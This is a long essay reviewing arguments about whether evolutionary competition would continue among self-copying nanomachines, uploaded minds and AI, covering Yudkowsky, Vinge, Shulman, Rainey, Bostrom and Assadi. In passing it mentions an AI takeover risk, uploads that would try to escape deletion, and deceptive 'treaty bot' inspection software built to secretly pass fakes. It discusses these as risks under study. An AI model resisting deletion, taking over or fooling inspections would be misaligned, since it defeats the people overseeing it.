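A reader asked why the device should use encryption instead of a simple checksum, which also detects errors and takes less work. Another reader suggested that encryption is safer because a device can't read its blueprint, and so can't copy itself, if an error damages its decryption routine. With a checksum, a device whose checking routine is damaged might keep copying without any check.

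The main objection, raised by one commenter, is that encryption is a substantial competitive handicap, because the device has to keep decrypting its instructions and cannot adapt to new enemies or surroundings. The commenter expected this handicap to lead people eventually to build devices that do evolve. Another reader answered that living things must use most of their resources to avoid being killed by one another, and that fragile devices might avoid such an arms race from the start. But that works only if everyone cooperates, and each builder would still gain by leaving the encryption out.

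The guidelines try to deal with this by changing the incentives. They recommend that governments, companies and individuals who refuse to follow responsible principles should, if possible, suffer a competitive disadvantage in access to patents, technology and markets. Under this approach, stopping selection among the devices requires reversing the selection pressure on their builders. The guidelines also warn that a ban that is 99.99% effective leaves development to the 0.01% who evade it. Encryption can therefore stop accidental evolution only in the devices of people who use it.

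Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, favour two stricter designs. In a "broadcast architecture", the device carries no blueprint and has to receive its instructions from outside. In a "vitamin architecture", it needs a substance that doesn't exist in nature. They think these measures remove almost any possibility of copying outside a controlled setting, and they report that the physicist Freeman Dyson found the guidelines perhaps "a bit too cautious". Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, goes further, arguing that manufacturing doesn't need self-sufficient replicators because specialised tools in a factory can do the job. A tool removed from such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. Jacobstein still expects that terrorists could engineer something worse, though with considerable difficulty.

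All of these designs suit devices that never need to change. A mind that learns is a harder case because, as proponents of substrate-needs convergence point out, its designer has no fixed original to compare with what the mind has learned. The nanodevice argument shows that a designer can prevent selection in a simple machine, but not that the same method works for minds.

### The resource wall

Yudkowsky admits that one kind of error could get past the encryption. If a robot arm failed to attach a certain carbon atom, and as a result built an arm that failed in the same way, the fault would pass from parent to offspring without appearing in the blueprint. He calls this a prion, after the misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold.

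He then estimates how much such a fault could help a device. If ordinary devices copy themselves every 1,000 seconds, a device with one less atom to attach might take 999.99999 seconds, an advantage of about 7 billionths per doubling. If half of the devices had the fault, their share would rise by less than two billionths in a generation. The correlation between having the fault and copying faster could be perfect, but selection depends on covariance, which also reflects the size of the differences.

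Even this tiny advantage would let the faulty type win if devices kept dying and making room for new ones. The faulty type would need about 660 million generations to go from 1% of the population to 50%. At 1,000 seconds per generation, that is only 21,000 years, about twice the time since people began farming.

The argument therefore depends on the devices running out of material. One kilogram of them would need about 82 doublings to reach the mass of the Earth, which would take 23 hours at 1,000 seconds per doubling. Another 18 doublings would equal the mass of the Sun. A total of about 177 would equal the mass of the ordinary matter in the observable universe, if the devices could reach it in time. Once all the matter is used, new devices can be made only from the atoms of old ones.

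Selection can do a lot in 82 doublings if the advantage is large, and almost nothing if it is small.

| Advantage per doubling | Share after 82 doublings, starting from 1% |
|---|---|
| 7 billionths (the faulty arm) | 1.0000006% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 2.2% |
| 3% | 10% |
| 10% | 96% |

Whether selection continues depends on whether anything dies. Yudkowsky expected diamond-based devices to be so durable that less than one further generation might pass before the death of the Sun. His greatest fear about "grey goo", a mass of runaway self-copying machines, was that it could eat the Earth and then nothing interesting would ever happen again. In that case, selection would stop only after the machines had replaced everyone.

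The wall also holds only while the devices leave one another alone. A device that could take its neighbours apart for their atoms would free up resources and restart selection, much like the brush fire Leitl imagined in 1998. Encryption makes such a device very unlikely to arise by accident, but somebody could build one.

The resource wall is a good argument about durable objects, but it applies poorly to programs. The number of computers limits how many programs can run at once, yet people delete programs all the time, and a processor can run something new a moment later. An AI population that had filled every computer on Earth could still go through many generations a day.

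### One broken switch

The best reply to the 2007 essay is the comment about self-copying robots with a broken off switch. The commenter accepted that Yudkowsky's conditions may be necessary for complex structures to evolve, but denied that they are necessary for a disaster.

Even rare copying errors would be enough. If a company made a billion such devices and the switch's instructions went wrong once in 100 million copyings, about ten devices would have a broken switch. One of them, doubling every 1,000 seconds, would have a billion descendants in a little over eight hours. These descendants would be slightly simpler than the original design because they would lack a working switch.

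Encrypting the blueprint would prevent this particular accident. Any fault in the blueprint would then be fatal, so a broken switch could come only from a mistake in building the device, and the device's offspring would normally have working switches. The faulty device would make about 86 extra devices a day, but its descendants would not multiply exponentially.

The same reader's other example is harder to prevent. Robin Hanson has described space colonists who burn up the resources they pass in order to spread faster. Even if such colonists are very rare at first, they will eventually dominate the frontier. This can happen without copying errors, because the fast spreaders are there from the start and may have chosen their way of life. Perfect copying helps them, because it keeps their descendants just as fast.

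The reply shows a difference between Yudkowsky's two versions of the argument. In 2004 he listed the conditions for a "noticeable" amount of selection pressure, and in 2007 the conditions for selection strong enough to produce complex adaptations. The 2007 claim is much easier to defend. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) similarly argues that variation, heredity and selection are enough for a limited kind of evolution but not for the open-ended kind that keeps producing new things. Simulations with only these ingredients eventually reach diminishing returns.

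Yudkowsky therefore has good reason to deny that competition among companies or nanodevices will build anything like an eye. He also shows that selection can be extremely weak, and that a designer can sometimes eliminate it. But people who fear displacement by uploads or AI agents are mostly worried about sorting, and intelligent designers could supply the fast-growing type, which is the hardest part for evolution to produce.

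## The view that competition continues but the losers are absorbed

Metzger and Yudkowsky argued mostly about whether selection would last. In *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, written for the 1996 British National Science Fiction Convention, Vinge took continued competition for granted and asked what happens to the losers. He thought people find evolution frightening because they picture animals, which have a strong sense of the boundary between themselves and everything else. He preferred bacteria and business corporations as models for the period after machines overtake humans.

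Vinge calls bacterial evolution a competition "in which little is ever lost". Bacteria can pass genes directly to one another, even between very different types. They also compete and eat one another, but Vinge says that just as often, losers and winners both contribute genes to later solutions. He compares the bacterial kingdom to a library holding some four billion years of solutions. When oxygen built up in the air about two billion years ago, it drove the bacteria that could not tolerate it from the open surface. They still live in airless places, and other bacteria can still acquire their genes. Vinge thinks bacteria use this library when they become resistant to a new antibiotic.

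Corporations compete mainly in knowledge. When one fails, its staff can take what they know elsewhere, and very few of them die. Corporations can also merge, split and grow to almost any size, which bacteria can't.

Vinge combined the two models in a worldwide network of billions of reasoning nodes, many of them superhuman. Nodes with slow connections to the rest would have recognisable identities, but these would keep changing as the connections changed. A very large mind might form to work on a hard problem and then break up into "smaller souls", some perhaps the size of a human mind, for jobs that require moving around or relying on a poor connection. Minds that lost a competition would take part in whatever came next. The persistent self, which most people see as the basis of their existence, would be lost. Vinge found this world frightening too, but he thought it need not be cruel or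 lead to extinction.

### The 1998 discussion

The essay reappeared in 1998 in Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's ideas. Thirteen did, and a two-week debate on the Extropians' list followed. Vinge attached the essay to his replies as one possible scenario.

He didn't think it guaranteed anyone's safety. In the same replies he said his version of the Singularity might destroy humanity as a side effect. He was especially afraid of a sudden leap to superintelligence during an arms race, with two countries taking bigger and bigger risks in the final hours. The essay is therefore mainly about how superhuman minds might treat one another, and it doesn't show that they would absorb people instead of pushing them aside.

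Damien Sullivan, who took part in the debate, thought that much of what Vinge described had already happened. For example, companies and workers had come together to send people to the Moon, then dispersed to other projects. Sullivan expected direct links between minds to make such reorganisation more efficient without changing how it works, but thought the individuals involved might lose what it means to be human. He added that people might dissolve into an "inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist saw only a modest rise in output.

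Sullivan's economist points to a weakness in the corporate model. A bankrupt company's employees survive because they are separate from the company. If a posthuman mind is like the employee, it can lose a competition and move on. If it is like the company, its memories and skills may continue in other minds, much as a rival may buy a bankrupt firm's patents. Nobody would say that the sale meant the firm had survived. In Vinge's scenario, minds of every size form and break up, so both cases probably occur.

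### What survives when a bacterium loses

Bacteria exchange genes, but they still attack one another. About a quarter of the species in one large group, the Gram-negative bacteria, carry genes for a "type VI secretion system", according to *Repression of the Type VI Secretion System (T6SS) During Biofilm Formation*. The system works like a spear, injecting poisons into neighbouring cells.

The bacterium that causes cholera uses the spear to get genes. It often grows on the shells of tiny sea animals, and a substance in the shells switches on both the spear and the machinery for taking up DNA. Matthey, Stutzmann and colleagues (2019), in *Neighbor predation linked to natural competence fosters the transfer of large genomic regions*, grew a killer strain for 30 hours alongside a victim strain whose spear they had disabled. They sequenced 60 killers that had picked up a marker gene from the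 victims. On average, these had acquired almost 70,000 letters of the victims' DNA. In a related experiment, when the researchers disabled the killers' spear too, the uptake of two marker genes fell by about 98% and 99%.

This supports Vinge's claim that what a loser "knew" can outlive it, but the victim died and little of its DNA survived in the killers. The cholera genome is about four million letters long, so even these killers had taken on less than 2% of a victim's genome. Only about one killer in 5,600 had picked up the marker gene.

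Gene exchange can even create new conflicts. Thomas, Watve and colleagues (2017), in *Horizontal Gene Transfer of Functional Type VI Killing Genes by Natural Transformation*, showed that cholera bacteria can acquire genes for new poisons from other strains and use the poisons to kill neighbouring cells. A cell that does so can dramatically outcompete its parent strain, but it comes into conflict with cells that used to be its clones.

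Bacteria can also share genes without killing each other. One can give a neighbour a copy of a resistance gene and keep its own, so that both survive the antibiotic. That neighbour adapts by copying, whereas cholera bacteria that kill a neighbour replace it and keep a few of its genes. Weak boundaries allow both outcomes, so Vinge needs another reason to expect the gentler one among posthuman minds.

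### Uploads that agree to be deleted

Competition might weaken the boundaries between selves. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that competition would favour uploads who don't mind being deleted. Shulman expects them to form superorganisms, groups of related uploads whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Much of the advantage comes from saving a worker's state at the right moment. People's output varies a lot with tiredness, boredom and distraction. An employer could save an upload when it is rested and concentrating, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. Shulman thinks this might multiply productivity several times for jobs shorter than an hour. An upload that cares about its own survival would try to escape, but a member of a superorganism would accept deletion.

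The group could also try different training methods on thousands or millions of copies, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the others. It could test a saved copy's loyalties exhaustively before making more. Because its members share the same aims, they could limit how many copies they make of themselves to keep the price of their work from falling. A firm selling ordinary uploads would have to rely on the courts to prevent illegal copying.

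In a fully competitive market, even a modest advantage would be enough for a superorganism to displace ordinary uploads. People would keep copying uploads until wages only just covered the cost of the computers they ran on. Suppose an ordinary upload earns a dollar an hour and pays a dollar an hour for its hardware. If a superorganism can earn $1.10 an hour on the same hardware, it can bid the rent up to nearly $1.10, which the ordinary upload can't afford. In Vinge's account the losers stay involved, but a superorganism built from copies of one person may have little use for anyone else.

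Shulman's argument doesn't require most people to welcome deletion. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Shulman notes that this question is about a person's successor, not about a copy who will live on in someone's place. But other motives would also work, such as a soldier's willingness to die for a country. Because the process works by sorting, a few willing uploads would be enough to start with, provided that they multiply faster than the rest.

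Selection would nearly stop within a superorganism. If all the members are copies of the same saved state, deleting one and starting another doesn't change the make-up of the group. Copies do diverge as they have different experiences, but the group can replace each one before its values change. This would largely answer Leitl's fear that part of a clone would turn on the rest. However, a group that always returns to the same saved state can't learn. If it saves new states after useful training, as Shulman suggests, the training may change the copies' values as well as their skills, and the group's stability then depends on how well its tests detect those changes.

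Competition between groups could become much harsher. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack, although retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary individuals would face a 90% chance of death, but for a superorganism the loss would be little worse than the usual deletion and replacement of its members. The surviving tenth could restore the original number in about 3.3 doublings, which would take less than a month if they doubled every week and had the hardware.

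Shulman also thinks superorganisms could make peace more easily. Two rivals could set up joint inspection teams containing copies from both sides. The inspectors would send only short public messages and regularly return to their saved states, so they couldn't take secrets home. Enough such agreements could produce a singleton. That would reduce the danger of unrestrained competition, but the same loyal copies could also staff a permanent dictatorship.

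### Humans and AI as one individual

Biologists use the term "transition in individuality" for a process in which separate organisms or other entities become parts of a new individual, and selection acts on that individual as a whole. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* explains that the parts typically lose the ability to reproduce independently. Animals evolved from single cells in this way, and insect colonies evolved from solitary insects. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also discuss AI in terms of major transitions.

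In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey considers whether human societies could become like beehives, and thinks it extremely unlikely. A hive produces offspring hives that descend from a single queen, but societies don't reproduce this way. He compares one society expanding and replacing another to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain. Unrelated people also have a strong incentive to break rules that disadvantage them. These obstacles are much smaller for uploads. In Shulman's superorganism, the saved state plays the part of the queen, and all the workers are copies of it.

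Rainey thinks people are far more likely to form a new evolutionary individual with AI. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg compare this with the origin of complex cells, when two kinds of microbe merged. They describe a hypothetical AI system that spreads throughout society, advises people and mediates between them, but never copies itself. People would provide reproduction and energy, and the AI would handle information. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists early signs they see, including AI's influence on people's choice of partner and career, and a growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

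These are signs of dependence, but dependence isn't enough for selection. If all of humanity joined a single global AI, there would be only one such individual, and selection requires at least two types. Rainey addresses this problem in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026). "Autogenic" means that a lineage produces the new part itself instead of joining with an unrelated lineage. He describes three ways this might happen with AI, each with its own conditions.

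- **A lasting AI system that doesn't reproduce.** It could change which people have children and how many. Selection might begin to favour particular pairings of people and AI if, for example, institutions ensured that people reproduced only in conjunction with particular AI systems. But the pairings themselves would still have no offspring, so Rainey doesn't count them as full evolutionary individuals.
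- **AI systems that reproduce and evolve separately.** People would have to become reliably tied to particular AI lineages, and both partners would have to benefit from each other's reproduction. Because their interests could diverge, they might also need ways to punish cheating or to choose better partners.
- **AI that children inherit from their parents.** This requires a stable rule that each child receives an AI derived from the parents' own, with what it has learned from them. Nobody would have to put anything into human genes. Rainey considers this the clearest route to a new individual.

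Transmissible cancers show that a lineage can produce something that becomes a lineage of its own. In dogs and Tasmanian devils, some tumours have escaped the animal they began in and now spread from one animal to another. Although they came from an animal's own body, they have remained parasites rather than becoming cooperative.

Rainey's 2023 paper also reports an experiment on partnership. Researchers put two strains of bacteria together in 60 small wells, one that glowed green and a slower-growing one that glowed red. Every two days they discarded half of the communities and used each survivor to start two new ones. Green had taken over completely after 35 rounds when they picked the survivors at random, but both strains persisted when they picked the communities closest to an even mixture. Selection between groups can therefore overcome selection within them, at least while someone enforces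 it. The claim that partners would eventually stay together without enforcement rests mainly on theoretical models.

Rainey called such transitions between humans and AI "imminently realizable". A government could introduce an inheritance rule quickly, but selection would proceed only as fast as people have children. Thirty-five human generations take about 875 years. An inherited AI would probably be obsolete within a few years, and if one company sent the same updates to every family, the differences between families' AIs would largely disappear, leaving little for selection to act on.

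Businesses could change much faster. They vary and compete but don't normally reproduce, and Yudkowsky had argued that they inherit too little for selection to have much effect. Rainey points out that AI could change this. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions in a portable AI system, its owners could copy the system to a new place and recruit new staff. Competition would favour the firms that copied themselves most reliably, and Rainey expects these firms to select, train and keep people according to how well they complied with the AI. This seems the most plausible of his examples, because firms already have reasons to copy themselves this way and doing so requires no change in how people have children.

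The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that Rainey is setting out conditions, not predicting that any of this will happen.

### What it means to adapt

Hochberg has said that a merger with AI would not necessarily be threatening, since many of the great evolutionary transitions involved a loss of autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms of life. But a more stable whole does not guarantee that its parts do well. When two microbes merged to form the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having created AI would not protect them.

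Whether an absorbed competitor adapted depends on what had to survive. The mitochondrion's ancestor was enormously successful by number of copies, with descendants in almost every animal and plant cell, but none of them can live alone. It is easier to say that a forager who learned to farm adapted, because the forager was still the same person afterwards.

A useful test of absorption is whether the part can still leave the whole. An employee can resign from a company, but a mitochondrion can't live outside a cell. People who rely on AI for their work or memory can still stop, though stopping may become harder over time. If a person could leave only by dying or becoming unable to function, describing the change as adaptation would hide most of what had happened.

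Being free to leave the group is also different from keeping one's own mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, a reply to Rainey and Hochberg, Shi (2026) points out that a new evolutionary individual need not have a single mind, and that minds can become more integrated without forming a new unit of selection. In Shi's strongest form of integration, a person and an AI would jointly maintain and revise the same memories of events, but Shi finds no evidence that this exists yet. People in one of Rainey's self-copying firms could therefore keep their own thoughts but lose much of their freedom, while the minds in Vinge's network could lose their identities without anyone dominating them.

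In the 1998 debate, Vinge compared becoming superhuman to an embryo's growth into a child, a change he thought too great to call mere enhancement. With Shulman's uploads, the disagreement is about whether deletion is death. Competition would favour uploads that think it isn't, whether or not they are right, so if nearly all uploads came to hold that view, their agreement would be poor evidence that nobody had died.

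## The view that selection continues by default and must be brought under control

Vinge expected the losers of future competition to live on inside the winners. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considers a worse possibility, in which the winners are rich, intelligent and complex but feel nothing. He does not predict this, but he argues that if unguided competition leads to a terrible outcome, people can avoid it only by taking control of their own evolution, which only a singleton could do.

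### Why past progress proves little

Life began as single cells and now includes animals that talk and reason, and people have become healthier and richer over the past few centuries. Bostrom uses the term "Panglossian", after the incurable optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, for the belief that this record is a good reason to trust evolution in future.

Life's long record of success on Earth might be luck, and we would find it hard to tell. Suppose life dies out early on 999 of every 1,000 planets where it begins. Only the remaining planet has observers, and they look back on billions of years of success, just as they would if life nearly always succeeded. Both hypotheses predict that observers will find a successful past, so finding one doesn't favour either. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect. It removes a reason for optimism but doesn't justify pessimism, and he allows that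 a closer study of evolutionary history might overcome the problem.

Most of the paper does not depend on this argument. Even if intelligent life was almost certain to arise, the conditions that favoured it may not last.

### Minds for hire and endless work

Bostrom's scenario of "Mindless Outsourcers" starts with uploads that copy themselves freely. Researchers then learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind, such as its skill at arithmetic or language, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, so standards spread. An upload can rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts, hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually pay an executive module to read its goals and run its affairs. Uploads that insist on doing all this themselves are less efficient, and the outsourcers outcompete them.

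This might not happen if the modules have to fit one another so closely that the most efficient bundle is about the size of a human mind. Bostrom sees no good reason to count on that. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy a skill or send large amounts of data straight to another brain.

He also has to show that a world of modules would be worth less than ours. He thinks a conscious upload matters as much as anyone else. But he compares a world of modules to corporations and nation states, which are very complex but which people usually value only for what they do for humans. A world made up entirely of such things could be immensely productive and have nobody in it to benefit. The comparison is suggestive at best, because a corporation's parts are conscious even if the corporation isn't, and nobody knows whether a rented language module, or a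 network of a billion of them, would feel anything.

Whether competition would remove consciousness also depends on whether consciousness puts a mind at a disadvantage. In an October 2004 discussion of the paper on the SL4 mailing list, Jeff Medina saw no advantage in removing it, since blind people are no fitter than sighted ones. The comparison is poor because blindness takes away information as well as experience. Michael Wilson replied that human subjectivity comes from inconsistent reasoning and a poor view of one's own mind, so a mind built without these flaws would get more out of the same computer. Neither had evidence from an actual mind of this kind. If consciousness is not a disadvantage, selection won't act against it, though it could still disappear by accident.

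In Bostrom's other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the workers are conscious, but competition rewards only non-stop, repetitive labour. A taste for humour, love, art, sport and friendship helped our ancestors to reproduce, but Bostrom questions whether we can be confident that it will keep helping.

Art and play might survive as signals if future minds need to prove their quality. Biologists explain much apparently useless behaviour as costly signalling. Only a healthy peacock can maintain an enormous tail, so the tail is good evidence of health. Bostrom doubts that display would survive for this reason, because much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads reproduce by copying. Future minds may also have more efficient ways to prove their quality, much as a bank asks for account statements instead of looking at a customer's watch. Even if display survives, it may not be a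 kind worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed at potlatch ceremonies by destroying vast amounts of wealth in public.

The point about mates is the weakest of these, because Bostrom himself quotes a passage that treats the Moon landings as a prestige display by nations, which don't have mates. The point about banks is much harder to answer, because an auditor who can inspect a mind directly would learn little more from a poem.

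### The dream time

Bostrom thinks people have so much leisure today because human preferences are poorly adapted to the present environment. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate sperm to every bank that would take it, but few men do. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support. Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, which is limited by small families and the many years a child takes to grow up. Uploads that copied themselves freely would escape both limits, since a copy is an adult at once, and incomes would fall to subsistence, as in the upload market that Shulman describes.

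Hanson made a similar argument in his 2009 essay *This Is the Dreamtime*. As he summarises it in *dreamtime drift* (2024), our distant ancestors and descendants both live in fragmented, slow-growing worlds, with incomes close to subsistence and behaviour close to what helps them survive and reproduce. People in the rich world today, by contrast, can live long and happily while acting on wildly false beliefs, because their wealth protects them from the consequences. He expects our descendants to remember this as the period when people could most easily believe and act on things that did them no good.

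In *Dreamtime Social Games* (2019), Hanson argues that safety changes what people admire as well as weakening the pressure to be useful. Hunters gain status in a famine and warriors gain it in a war. When a society has felt safe for a long time, in his account, status goes instead to wit, taste and good connections, as it did at Versailles and does at Google.

In biology, a "spandrel" is a trait that arose as a by-product of something else, without being selected for itself. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, calls the present an "age of spandrels" because art, science and social norms mostly don't help some people out-reproduce others. Ideas compete for human attention, but this competition adapts the ideas to people. Tomasik expects that, if scarcity returns as Hanson predicts, concern for the powerless will fade along with the slack that allowed it.

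The forecast depends on renewed population growth as well as a limit to economic growth. If the economy stopped growing and the population stayed level, people would remain as rich as before. To show how the population might grow again, Bostrom and Hanson both cite the Hutterites, a religious community in North America that opposes birth control. Bostrom gives their average as nine children per woman. If such a group began as one person in 10,000, among people who have two children per woman, it would make up half the population after about six generations, provided that all the children survived and kept to their parents' ways. But later generations may not keep to those ways. The figure of nine comes from research published in 1953, and Hutterite families have become much smaller since then. The dream time may therefore last much longer among people than any one group's birth rate suggests,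 but it could end very quickly among uploads, because a few that liked copying themselves could pass on that preference exactly.

Hanson now thinks that in 2009 he failed to consider how hard and painful it might be for selection pressure to rise again.

### Changing what succeeds

Bostrom calls minds that keep their consciousness and their taste for worthwhile activities "eudaemonic". He would count it as a disaster if they died out, or if they kept their numbers while others took nearly all other resources, which could have supported more lives worth living. He cares about the absolute amount of resources that eudaemonic minds have, so he would welcome unconscious robots that increased it.

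He rejects the idea that the winners of such a competition would deserve to win. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would call that a good result. So he looks for ways to prevent such a competition.

One way to control selection is to stop dangerous types from arising. Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom thinks that encryption and error correction could make copying almost perfect. But new types also appear when minds combine modules, add abilities, learn or mature, and ruling all of that out would take a completely static society. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would gladly multiply and outsource if they could. In the SL4 discussion, Sebastian Hagen wrote that turning himself into an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might be among the first things he did after uploading.

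The alternative is to change which types succeed. Laws and customs already do this by helping decide who prospers and who has children. A government could ban outsourcing, but Bostrom prefers a tax combined with subsidies for eudaemonic minds. Suppose an outsourced mind earns $1.20 an hour on hardware where an ordinary upload earns $1. A tax of 20 cents an hour would remove the advantage. If outsourcing brings in $3 an hour on some job, people will still outsource and pay the tax, so society keeps the largest gains, which it would lose under a ban.

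Bostrom gives three reasons for not leaving the survival of eudaemonic minds to the market. Powerful competitors might steal from these minds, get laws passed in their own favour, or be first to claim the unowned resources of space. Eudaemonic minds might change their preferences, or have descendants who don't share them. And a million people might all want such minds to exist in the far future while each spends nothing on it, because one person's contribution makes almost no difference.

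A single country cannot solve the problem either, since selection would reappear among countries. Suppose two powers start with economies of equal size, and one grows at 3% a year while the other grows at 2% because it protects leisure and consciousness. After about 470 years, the slower one would have only 1% of their combined economy. Bostrom adds that a power that foresaw this might abandon its policy long before anyone overran it. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can survive without being as productive as possible.

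Hagen doubted that efficiency would matter so much. Two civilisations are unlikely to reach superintelligence at the same time, he argued, so the one with the head start would win even if it wasted a lot of resources on eudaemonic minds. Wilson answered that the problem is competition within a civilisation. Even if a powerful AI stopped everyone from harming one another, he thought, conscious and unconscious minds would still compete unless something kept them apart. Hagen's point partly helps Bostrom, because it suggests that a singleton could sacrifice some efficiency for its policies without becoming vulnerable to conquest from outside, but it doesn't show that the policies are unnecessary.

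Bostrom also considers what would happen if nobody tried to create a singleton and a war for resources followed. Minds, unlike plants, can form alliances, so he doesn't expect the efficient side simply to exterminate the other. If minds could bind themselves permanently, perhaps by letting others inspect and fix their motives, some eudaemonic minds might bargain their way into the winning coalition and be permanently safe. But a permanent coalition with no rivals would itself be a singleton, and war would be a terrible way to create one.

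### Assadi's three safeguards

In Assadi's model, an evolutionary future can be avoided only with a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage. Defensive advantage is the main addition to Bostrom's idea of a singleton. Bostrom defines a singleton loosely enough to include a stable alliance, and even a shared moral code that enforces itself, so much of what Assadi calls strong coordination would already count as one.

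A world government might form voluntarily or by conquest. Britain went from about 1% of world output to about 15% during the industrial revolution, and Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to, say, 95%. That looks too high, because a country that started at 15% and grew relative to the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain would reach about 76%. A large economy also might not be enough, since even a small state can deter a much richer one with nuclear weapons.

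Coordination can work without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one spot each day, so everybody got a turn at the best ones. They policed the system themselves. Rival powers have a harder task, because they may hide their strength or break their promises. Better lie detection could help, and so could "treaty bots", machines that rivals build together to enforce an agreement. But Assadi points out how easily one side might cheat when building them. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked innocent but would secretly pass fakes. The winning program could register an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead.

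If defence has a strong enough advantage over attack, nobody needs to coordinate. A group can live as it likes and ignore more efficient neighbours, as some foragers on remote islands could before farmers had ships able to reach them. Space might provide similar protection. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. A group could compete hard until it was safe and then live by its own values, though it might have lost them by then.

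To estimate the chance of an evolutionary future, Assadi multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

Assadi doesn't recommend particular numbers. For illustration, if each of three safeguards has a 0.3 chance of appearing when the earlier ones have failed, the chance that none appears is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.34.

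| Chance of each safeguard, given that the earlier ones fail | Least chance of an evolutionary future |
|---|---|
| 10% | 73% |
| 30% | 34% |
| 50% | 13% |
| 80% | 0.8% |

These figures apply only if people survive and stay in charge long enough for competition to have its effect. If there is a 20% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first, the 34% figure falls to 27%.

The conditional probabilities are easy to get wrong. Poor lie detection would hinder both a voluntary world government and a treaty system, so the failure of one makes the failure of the other more likely. Strong defences would make world conquest harder, so a world that has escaped conquest is more likely than average to have them.

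The formula also gives a lower bound only if an evolutionary future is certain once all three safeguards have failed. That is doubtful, because selection might stay too weak to matter or might lead to a future that many people would have chosen. If the chance of avoiding an evolutionary future in one of these ways is 50%, the 34% falls to 17%. The model does support Assadi's more modest conclusion that only someone very confident in at least one safeguard can dismiss the possibility. The table shows how confident they would have to be, though they could be less confident if there were a fourth way to avoid an evolutionary future.

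### Whether competition leads to central authority

Competition may produce one of these safeguards. Creatures that return favours tend to outcompete neighbours that never cooperate, and Tomasik asks whether the long trend towards larger cooperating units will end in a world government. He leaves the question open, but notes that Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not. He also notes that the first general AI might take over the world without any gradual political union.

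History can support either answer. Assadi describes the same growth from bands of foragers to superpowers, but notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world. Even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only about a thousandth of the billion or so years that Earth may remain habitable.

There is also reason to expect the last step to differ from the earlier ones, because a world government has no rivals. Groups that suppress conflict among their members do well against groups that don't. Selection among bodies, for example, maintains their defences against cancer. Competition could produce a singleton, but if the singleton's internal controls then decayed, no better-run rival would replace it.

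### The case against a singleton

Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on the worst case, a totalitarian world government. Its subjects would have no free country to compare it with. Its rulers could let science and the economy stagnate, since nobody would overtake them, and could stay in power by avoiding all change.

Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton might reduce some risks while making a permanent global tyranny more likely, and he says that what to promote now is a separate question. A singleton could also be democratic and do very little beyond protecting its basic laws. But a singleton can steer evolution only because nothing can displace it, and nothing could displace a bad one either. The proposal's value therefore depends on the odds of getting a decent singleton, which Bostrom doesn't estimate. Assadi thinks promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising.

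A well-meaning singleton could be wrong about what to protect. Hagen asked what humour, sport and friendship had to do with the value of life, and what right anyone had to call a society worthless without understanding it. Wilson asked in reply what else human life consists of. That is a fair answer about human life, but it gives a singleton no way to judge very different minds. The singleton might subsidise machines that only appear conscious and tax ones that are. Bostrom would let it permit experiments and intervene if they went wrong, which helps with mistakes it can recognise.

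A singleton might also drift, and Hanson has warned that a world government could "rot", as firms, legal systems and old software do. Control gets harder with distance, and Bostrom suggests giving every group of space colonists a basic desire to obey the singleton's laws and to pass that desire on. Safety standards would improve with technology, so that the chance of a defection approached zero. But that chance would also have to fall fast enough. If the number of new colonies doubles in each round of settlement, each colony's chance of defecting has to fall by more than half each time, or defectors will keep appearing at least as often as before. Bostrom's better suggestion is to put off settling space until the singleton knows how to remain stable.

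Assadi questions whether trying to control selection would achieve anything. People worry about an evolutionary future largely because they think competition shapes history more than leaders do. If they are right, they should also doubt that today's leaders can prevent that future.

Finally, an unchosen future need not be bad. Competition produced much of what people value today, and Assadi notes that futurists disagree about what life in an evolutionary future would be like. Another SL4 member, Peter McCluskey, asked why anyone should be upset if fully informed people chose to leave consciousness behind. Wilson replied that a series of self-improvements might remove something precious and leave the later mind unable to notice or report the loss. A chosen future could also contain a great deal of suffering. Tomasik points out that a civilisation free of competition might simulate the evolution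 of life, including predators, or use learning programs that feel pain. He still thinks a future without Darwinian competition would probably be better.

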